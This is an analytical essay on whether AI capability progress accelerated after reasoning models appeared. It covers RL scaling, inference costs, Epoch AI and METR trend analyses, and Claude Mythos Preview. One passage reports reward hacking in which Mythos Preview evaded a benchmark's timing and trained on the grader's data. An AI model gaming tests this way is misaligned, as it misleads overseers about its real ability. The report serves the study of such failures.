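R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

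For example, take a model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and has a B of 2, close to the values of 1.8 to 2.0 that the researchers report for two versions of their method:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.4% | |
| 1 | 40.0% | 19.6 points |
| 10 | 59.6% | 19.6 points |
| 100 | 60.0% | 0.4 points |

A forecaster who saw only the first three rows might expect another 20 points from the next tenfold increase, and would get almost nothing.

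In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Reinforcement learning had therefore become more predictable than it was when OpenAI released o1, at least for a developer who had already started a run.

The ceiling can change, however. The researchers raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Larger batches and longer chains of thought also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly affected how quickly a model reached its ceiling. A method that looks better in a small experiment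 can have a lower ceiling.

These curves describe performance on problems similar to the training problems. A model that has reached its ceiling on one set of mathematics problems may be at the bottom of the curve for software engineering, and a new set of tasks can start a new curve. Predictions also become less reliable away from the original setting. Cheng and colleagues found that early results predicted later ones better for some mixtures of training problems and some test subjects than for others. Shen and colleagues add that a ceiling is hard to estimate from a run that hasn't come close to it.

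### Climbing a new curve while spending is small

In his January 2025 essay On DeepSeek and Export Controls, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained the speed of early progress in economic terms. He wrote that what developers scale up changes from time to time. From 2020 to 2023 it was mainly pretraining, and in 2024 reinforcement learning on chains of thought became a new focus. He argued that companies had spent so little on this that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains. He expected companies to raise it quickly to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and described the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models as temporary.

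DeepSeek's figures fit this account. Training R1-Zero and R1 cost about $294,000, and Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. A company can afford to scale up a $300,000 training run a thousandfold, but not a pretraining run that already costs $100 million.

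Amodei's account also supports Christiano's argument that the easiest gains come when people have spent little on something. It implies that growth this fast has to end once the new stage takes up a large share of the total budget.

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if developers kept increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total compute, which was rising roughly fourfold a year. A rough calculation from DeepSeek's figure gives a similar answer. If reinforcement learning starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning catches up in about seven months.

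The slowdown could be sharp. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 10 points to a test score, growing tenfold every four months adds 30 points a year, while growing fourfold a year adds only 6. A chart of scores would appear to show a slope change during the rapid scale-up. Afterwards the rate would fall back, and the episode would look more like a level jump that took a year or two. Better methods, larger base models or new kinds of training problems could prevent this by shifting the curve that relates scores to the amount of reinforcement learning, as they did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

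### Ord on inference compute

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks most of the gain from reasoning models comes from longer answers. Developers pay for training once, but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point.

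For each test, Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, and found that the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. He extended this line back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the gain from training when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

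| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gain on MATH took up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. They compared the older model with the newer one while the newer model's separate reasoning mode was off. They noted that its chain of thought was still about twice as long, which made their split uncertain. Ord's comparison at equal numbers of tokens allows for this difference.

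As Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, so the larger share of the gain needed both the training and the extra tokens. The percentages therefore don't show that the older model could have achieved 82% of the gain just by writing more. His split describes how developers pay for the improvement better than what caused it. It also rests on one pair of models, and Ord couldn't test whether the gain from a second round of reinforcement learning would divide the same way.

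In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. For a model like R1-Zero, that much reinforcement learning would cost 375 times as much as pretraining. He concluded that developers had managed such increases only because they started from a very low base, and that most future gains from this kind of training would require ever longer and more expensive answers.

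### Greenblatt's response

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argues that rising inference costs make AI less competitive with people only if models cost more to run on the same tasks. Costs may also be rising because models are doing larger tasks, which would be more expensive for people to do as well.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $2. If a later model does a ten-hour task for $20, the cost is ten times higher but still 2% of what the person would charge. If the ten-hour task costs $500 instead, the model costs 50% as much as the person, and Ord's concern applies. In Greenblatt's tests, models were also improving at mathematics problems they had to answer without a chain of thought, which longer reasoning can't explain.

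In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to let models do more of those steps per token. The first model to manage a hard task may therefore be expensive to run. But the cost of a given level of ability then falls quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

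Greenblatt's distinction doesn't remove the extra cost that Ord measured, because the newer model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older one on the same MATH problems. But if costs fall 13-fold a year, a thirtyfold increase disappears in about 16 months. The expense of long reasoning is therefore more likely to delay the wide use of a new ability than to prevent it. It would become a lasting limit only if the length of the answers needed for the same tasks kept growing faster than the cost of producing them fell.

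## Measuring the break in trend around 2024

By 2026, developers had released enough reasoning models for researchers to test whether the new training had raised capability just once or made it rise faster from then on.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The others were indices that Epoch AI built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of programming tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the time in years:

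| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Constant within each group of models |
| Broken line | Straight, with at most one break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
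| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if the trend hasn't changed. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors in their predictions for later models. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cut-off. This test gives some protection against the false alarms that Ho and colleagues got when they fitted broken lines to simulated steady progress.

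The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the reasoning split predicted best. It fits one line to reasoning models and another to all other models, each with its own height and slope. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with four ways of preparing the data. One way was to draw a straight line between successive record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split, so we can't tell from the data whether progress moved to a new constant rate or has kept speeding up. A forecaster in mid-2024 also could not have drawn the second line, because no developer had yet released a reasoning model.

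WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

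### The size of the jump

Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis in September 2026. It fitted one line to the ten models that had set a record among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted a second line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by 14.

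OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On that day the reasoning line stands at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, and the unrounded slope of the older line is 6.4 points a year:

(137.3 − 132.6) / 6.4 = 0.73 years, or about nine months

The gap then widens because the slopes differ. The last row below extends the non-reasoning line beyond its final model:

| Date | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line | Gap in points | Gap at the earlier rate |
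|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 9 months |
| 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 16 months |
| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 18.2 | 34 months |

By June 2026, the initial jump accounted for less than 5 of the 18 points and the steeper slope accounted for the rest, so measuring only the jump would have missed most of the change.

On this index, the clear departure from the old trend came in December 2024, three months after the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval for each trend line, the range where the next record-setting model should fall. On 12 September 2024, these ranges were about 127.3 to 137.7 for non-reasoning models and 133.3 to 140.6 for reasoning models. The scores of o1-mini (136.6) and o1-preview (135.8), both released that day, lie where the two ranges overlap. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in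 December, when the upper limit for non-reasoning models was about 139.

Prediction intervals allow for the scatter of individual models around a line, which is much larger than the uncertainty about the line's position, so their overlap isn't evidence that the two lines are really one. The overlap does mean that the nine-month figure depends on a fitted starting point. Measured from o1-mini's actual score instead, the jump would be between seven and eight months.

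On the ECI, AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump would be a sudden rise of 64 points. Scores rose 36 points in total from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The jump of September 2024 was less than a tenth of the threshold, and even the lead that reasoning models had by June 2026 was less than a third of it. The acceleration might still have qualified for AI Impacts' separate list of sharp changes in the rate of progress.

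Progress also showed no sign of slowing by June 2026, though some had expected it to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training budgets. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the reasoning line. The slope may even have changed again. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

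### METR's revised doubling times

METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 it compared this steady exponential growth with a hyperbolic curve, and the exponential fitted much better. An acceleration was hard to see then because the first reasoning models were only six months old.

When METR moved to its larger set of tasks in January 2026, the recent doubling times became shorter:

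| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year. One that doubles every 131 days grows about 7-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

Part of the revision came from the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, the original GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The two models came out 877 days apart, so the estimated doubling time between them fell from about 188 to 148 days, although neither model had changed. METR did not retest any models from before 2023, and its figure for the whole period combines old and new estimates. The revised tasks therefore can't show how the rate since 2023 compares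 with the rate before.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling times less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no human successes. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The human times may still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short, which could change the doubling time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised set, and the rest are guesses.

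A more serious problem is that, as Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Leading models crossed that range in about a year. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 was at 3.6 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 on the original tasks. Even steady growth in ability would have looked like an acceleration that year.

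If this were the whole explanation, the horizon would have grown more slowly after passing 30 minutes, but it kept doubling at about the same rate. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.6 to 60 minutes on the revised tasks, doubling about every 117 days. It then rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 113 days. Since the later doublings were harder to get, ability must have been growing faster in 2025 than in 2024. However, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain. At the lower end of its interval, 170 minutes, the later doubling time would be about 180 days.

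The acceleration also came without a second large jump. Greenblatt (August 2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, as companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 had managed a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. These figures predate METR's revision, but they fit a steeper trend better than a series of jumps.

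### Reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model

Comparing models with the same base avoids most of the other differences between the models on the two trend lines. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one such pair, and Alibaba released another. The ranges in brackets are Epoch AI's 90% intervals:

| Base model | Non-reasoning version | Reasoning version | Gap in points | Gap at the earlier rate |
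|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | V3: 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | R1: 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 | 12 months |
| Qwen3-235B, by Alibaba | Instruct: 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | Thinking: 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 | 11 months |

DeepSeek released its two models within a month of each other, and Alibaba released both of its versions in July 2025. The intervals do not overlap in either case. Post-training and longer answers alone were therefore enough to produce a jump at least as large as the 4.7-point gap between the trend lines.

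The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The reasoning versions write much longer answers, so some of the gap comes from inference compute, as Ord argued. The non-reasoning versions also changed over time. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, and the new version scored 137.1, which closed 60% of the gap to the original R1. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both versions of V3, so the improvement probably came from better post-training. If a developer also uses reinforcement learning on checkable problems for its ordinary assistant, the gap between the two versions will understate what the new training target added.

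The gap between versions was also no larger in July 2025 than in January, although the trend lines move apart by nearly 8 points a year, or about 4 points in six months. Two pairs from different companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they give some reason to think that part of the steeper slope came from improvements shared by both kinds of model.

R1's gain over V3, which has the same base model, was smaller on long software tasks. METR's measurements, in a table compiled by Epoch AI, put V3's time horizon at 18 minutes and R1's at 27. That is about half a doubling, or roughly four months of progress at seven months per doubling, compared with a year on the ECI. The intervals are wide (9 to 34 minutes for V3 and 13 to 51 for R1), so the true difference could be much larger or nonexistent. Still, the small gain is consistent with R1's results on individual tests, which improved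 a lot in mathematics but only a little in practical software engineering. It also means that R1's kind of training can't by itself account for the rapid growth in time horizons in 2025.

### GPT-4.5 and the return on pretraining

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the main example of a model built with the older approach during the same period. OpenAI scaled up pretraining and did not train the model to reason at length before answering.

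Pretraining was still producing gains with GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 on the ECI, eight points more than the version of GPT-4o from three months earlier. That score was two points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, which put GPT-4.5 about four months ahead of the trend.

But the full version of o1 had scored five points higher than GPT-4.5 ten weeks earlier, and even o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January, scored 141.5. R1 also beat GPT-4.5, by two points. Epoch AI estimates that R1's entire training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of Epoch's rough estimate for the original GPT-4 of 2023.

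Some of R1's advantage came from two years of more efficient training rather than from reasoning. V3 had already scored seven points more than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. A fairer conclusion is that in early 2025, a developer with a strong base model could gain more from reasoning training than from another round of pretraining, and at much lower cost. The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues suggest that a better base model would also have made the reasoning training more productive.

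GPT-4.5 is also the last non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's analysis, which treats every later release as a reasoning model for simplicity. This barely affects the upper line, because only record-setting models count towards it. But the analysis can't show how the lower line would have continued if the leading companies had kept working on non-reasoning models. The available evidence comes from Chinese developers that were behind the frontier. In July 2025 the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B scored about one point above the extended lower line, and Kimi K2, another model that did not write long reasoning, scored nearly three points above it. Non-reasoning models from the leading companies would presumably have scored higher still.

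### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Researchers can also test what changed by stopping models from writing any reasoning and checking whether ability still accelerated from one model to the next. If better pretraining caused the break, it should also appear when models answer immediately. Ward, Gould and Woodruff ran this test in 2026 with colleagues at Redwood Research and other organisations, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

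The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and limits on output format to make each model answer without reasoning first, then estimated its time horizon by METR's method.

This horizon doubled about every 373 days and was still only about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Over three years, that rate multiplies a horizon by about 8, while METR's rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, multiplies it by about 330. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which they think produced most of the capability gains since then.

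The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, so the data are consistent with anything from METR's long-run rate to a far slower one. The researchers also had to rely on an AI model's estimates of how long people would take on some benchmarks, so they repeated the analysis with a measure of difficulty that doesn't require human times, the smallest number of reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve a problem. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571.

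The steady trend is good evidence that pretraining did not suddenly speed up in 2024, but it doesn't rule out a modest acceleration, because only a few of the 14 models come from each period. The method may also underestimate how much recent models have improved at answering immediately. A developer that trains a model to reason at length has little reason to make it good at immediate answers, and Ward and colleagues note that being forced to answer briefly may be unfamiliar to such models.

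### Why the break might predate o1

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to contradict the idea that reasoning models caused the break. It covered 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted a line with a single bend to the 17 that had set records. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The line's slope rose from 8.3 points a year before the bend to 15.5 after it.

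The evidence for some kind of bend was fairly strong. Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured the bent line over the straight one, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line beat the straight one in 80% to 90% of resamples. The date of the bend was much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Even so, the whole interval falls before the release of o1-preview.

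The method itself pushes the date back, however. Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet at the bend, so the fit could show a slope change but not a level jump. If there really was a jump, a line without one has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores. The two lines in the September 2026 update show how much this matters. They are 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and they converge by 7.8 points for each year they are extended into the past:

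4.7 / 7.8 = 0.60 years, or about seven months

The lines cross in early February 2024, so a method that forces them to meet could date the break to the first half of 2024 even if nothing unusual had happened before September. When Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons, the break came in October 2024, with a 40% increase in the rate.

Non-reasoning models did improve faster in 2024, though, and the choice of method can't explain that. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then 11.1 points the following year, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The slope of 6.4 points a year covers both years. Compared with the second year alone, the reasoning line is only about 1.3 times as steep, and the September 2024 jump equals about five months of progress at that rate instead of nine months at the slower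 one.

The flat year may be partly measurement error. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version OpenAI released three months later scored only 121.9. If the original GPT-4 was at about 122, non-reasoning models would have improved by 4 or 5 points in the first year, and still about twice as fast in the second. Other companies may have been catching up with an unusually strong model and then competing to pass it. Developers may also have been improving post-training in general, not just reasoning. The ECI contains no information on training methods, so it can't separate these explanations.

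Epoch AI is similarly cautious about its own label, "reasoning models". In the same few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning in post-training and released models that write out long reasoning. Comparing reasoning models with other models therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes.

The evidence for what caused the jump in level is therefore stronger than the evidence for what caused the slope. Comparisons of models with the same base show that reasoning training, together with the longer answers it made useful, can raise scores by about six points, but they do not show why scores kept rising by 14 points a year afterwards. The experiments on reinforcement learning offer a plausible reason, since companies were rapidly increasing their spending on it and adding new kinds of problems. However, non-reasoning models also improved faster,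 which suggests that other improvements contributed.

It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond mathematics and programming. The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards these subjects, where answers are easy to check. They also cover many of the same models, so they are not independent evidence of the acceleration. METR has found exponential growth in time horizons in other fields too, although the horizons' lengths differ greatly between fields. But its main tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

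## 2025–2026: Training on long tasks, and jumps with other causes

DeepSeek had trained R1 mostly on problems with a single, checkable answer, and the model improved only slightly at practical software engineering. Developers then extended reinforcement learning to tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing a large program or booking a trip on a website. Capability also rose in this period for reasons that may have little to do with new training targets. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the hardest case to explain.

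### How training on long tasks works

The developer first builds an environment, a simulated workplace containing a task, some tools and a way to check the result. For a software task, it might hold a copy of a program with a known bug, a command line, and tests that fail until the model fixes the bug. Software starts many copies of the environment, and in each one the model reasons and makes tool calls until it marks the task as finished or runs out of time. A program then checks the final state, for instance by running the tests. Depending on the result, the training algorithm makes the whole attempt more or less likely, as it would a single answer. The algorithm doesn't train the model to produce the text that the tools returned, because the model didn't write it.

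In 2024, SWE-agent ran the same kind of loop without changing the model's parameters. Training now updates those parameters, so the model can learn habits such as rerunning the tests after every edit.

Small improvements in reliability matter much more on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 34 steps to 69, and halving the error rate again would roughly double it again. Task length therefore has no limit nearby, and steady gains in reliability could appear as steady doublings of the time horizon. This calculation leaves out the ability of real agents to notice and undo their mistakes.

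### How credit reaches early steps

The reward arrives only at the end, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier steps deserved it. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, doesn't try to do this within a single attempt. It gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, and useful steps stand out only on average:

average advantage of a step = (success rate with the step − overall success rate) / standard deviation of the rewards

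Suppose a model starts half its attempts by writing a test that reproduces the bug. Those attempts succeed 40% of the time and the others 20%, so the overall success rate is 30% and the standard deviation is 0.458. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.53 and each failed one gets −0.65. Attempts that start with the test have an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.458, or +0.22, so training slowly makes them more common.

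But in any one attempt, this signal is much smaller than the noise from luck. The average signal becomes as large as the noise after about 20 attempts that include the step. If the step changed the success rate by only 2 percentage points instead of 20, this would take about 2,100 attempts. Long tasks contain many steps with small effects, and each attempt costs more to run.

One remedy is to reward partial progress. Another is to train a second network, as PPO does, to estimate the chance of success at each point. If the estimate rises from 30% to 60% when the model opens the right file, that step earns a credit of 0.30 even if the attempt later fails. However, the second network's estimates can be wrong, and a model can collect partial rewards without finishing the task.

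The final check can have gaps too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two tricks the company had not seen before in these tests. Asked to speed up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the work out of the part of the program that the test timed. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic threw out those scores. In training, an undetected trick of this kind would earn a reward and become more common.

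### What developers disclose, and what happened to scores

Developers have disclosed far less about this training than DeepSeek did about R1's. Mythos Preview's system card describes the post-training as "substantial" but doesn't list the environments or their share of the compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), names science problems and coding among the things that reinforcement learning teaches. Outsiders can't calculate how much of the rise in any score came from training on long tasks.

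In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 22.0% of the computer tasks in OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80.8% and 72.7% in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 93.9% and 79.6% two months later.

Mythos Preview brought a jump on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, but stayed fairly close to the earlier trend on OSWorld, which tests computer use. This comparison uses the odds of success (successes divided by failures), because a small percentage-point gain can be a large improvement when scores are near 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds grew 4.4-fold in the 15 months before Opus 4.6. At that pace, they would have grown about 1.2-fold in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but they grew 3.7-fold. On OSWorld, the earlier pace implied 1.3-fold growth over the same two months, and the odds grew 1.5-fold.

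The comparison is rough because scaffolds changed over this period. SWE-bench also draws on public code that a model may have memorised. Anthropic found some signs of memorisation, but when it removed the suspect problems at its main filter setting, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a few partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The model had become much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model directly for that skill. Christiano's rule allows for sudden jumps in a skill like this, because developers weren't selecting for it.

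The improvement was not confined to security. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and with the better score of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using figures from the system card:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Change in mistakes | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (USAMO 2026) | 42.3 | 97.6 | −96% | 95.2 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.8 | 93.9 | −68% | 80.6 |
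| Searching very long inputs (GraphWalks) | 38.7 | 80.0 | −67% | 21.4 |
| Harder software problems (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4 | 77.8 | −52% | 57.7 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 65.4 | 82.0 | −48% | 75.1 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.3 | 94.5 | −37% | 94.3 |
| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 40.0 | 56.8 | −28% | 44.4 |
| Computer tasks (OSWorld) | 72.7 | 79.6 | −25% | 75.0 |

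The huge gain in olympiad mathematics mostly brought Anthropic level with OpenAI, but in software engineering Mythos Preview moved well ahead of every other model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it beat Opus 4.6 by three points with about a fifth of the tokens, so it didn't improve simply by thinking for longer.

To measure the overall change, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models and tried different releases as the break between them. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

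A single level jump would produce this kind of disagreement. Take an invented trend of 15 points a year and a new model that lands 6 points above it:

| Position of the break | Slope after the break | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the new model | 21 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 months before | 31 | 2.1 |
| 2 months before | 51 | 3.4 |

The closer the break is to the jump, the steeper the second line has to be. If a lasting change in slope had begun at Opus 4.5, both breaks would have given roughly the same new slope. But one model isn't enough to tell, and Mythos Preview's score had wide error bars because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

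The next model did not continue it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later and placed it 1.0 point above the old trend line, which by then had a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months of progress

Opus 4.7's lead was worth less than a month. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had not passed Mythos Preview either.

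The jump nearly disappears when Mythos Preview is compared with the whole industry. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and put the model at about 161, which may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's later trend line for reasoning models was at about 159.5 when Mythos Preview was released, so the model was about a month ahead of the trend. The conversions rely on Anthropic's own data. Anthropic's jump is compatible with this small lead if the company had been behind the industry's leading models and caught up.

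### Possible causes of the jump

Mythos Preview was probably a larger model. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times the size, although prices are weak evidence. A larger model would also explain the gains on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, whereas R1's training had barely improved factual recall. If Anthropic increased compute by more than usual for this one model, it brought forward later progress and couldn't repeat the increase every few months.

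Anthropic attributes the jump to human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret. The model may also have been larger, since the research may have been what made a larger model work. If the research instead produced a technique that needed little compute and worked at any model size, Opus 4.7 should have gained from it too, unless its training was already too far along.

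AI assistance looks like a small factor in this case. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the models that helped build it were weaker. Anthropic investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than people had first thought, or different. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

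Improvement in coding probably explains much of the gain in security. Finding a flaw in a program and fixing a bug both require a model to read unfamiliar code, form a guess and test it, so training on one should help with the other. This doesn't explain why coding improved so much, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it changed its training on long tasks.

Todd thinks chance and an unusually large increase in compute are the most plausible explanations. The return to trend with Opus 4.7 supports the compute explanation. A new training target could also be the cause, but a better base model seems more likely because handling of long inputs, expert knowledge and coding all improved together.

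### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal figures, including scores for unreleased models. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

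Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave an estimate of 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI assistance supplies 80% of the increase, it adds about 0.7 times the old rate and everything else about 0.2.

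Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to messier work.

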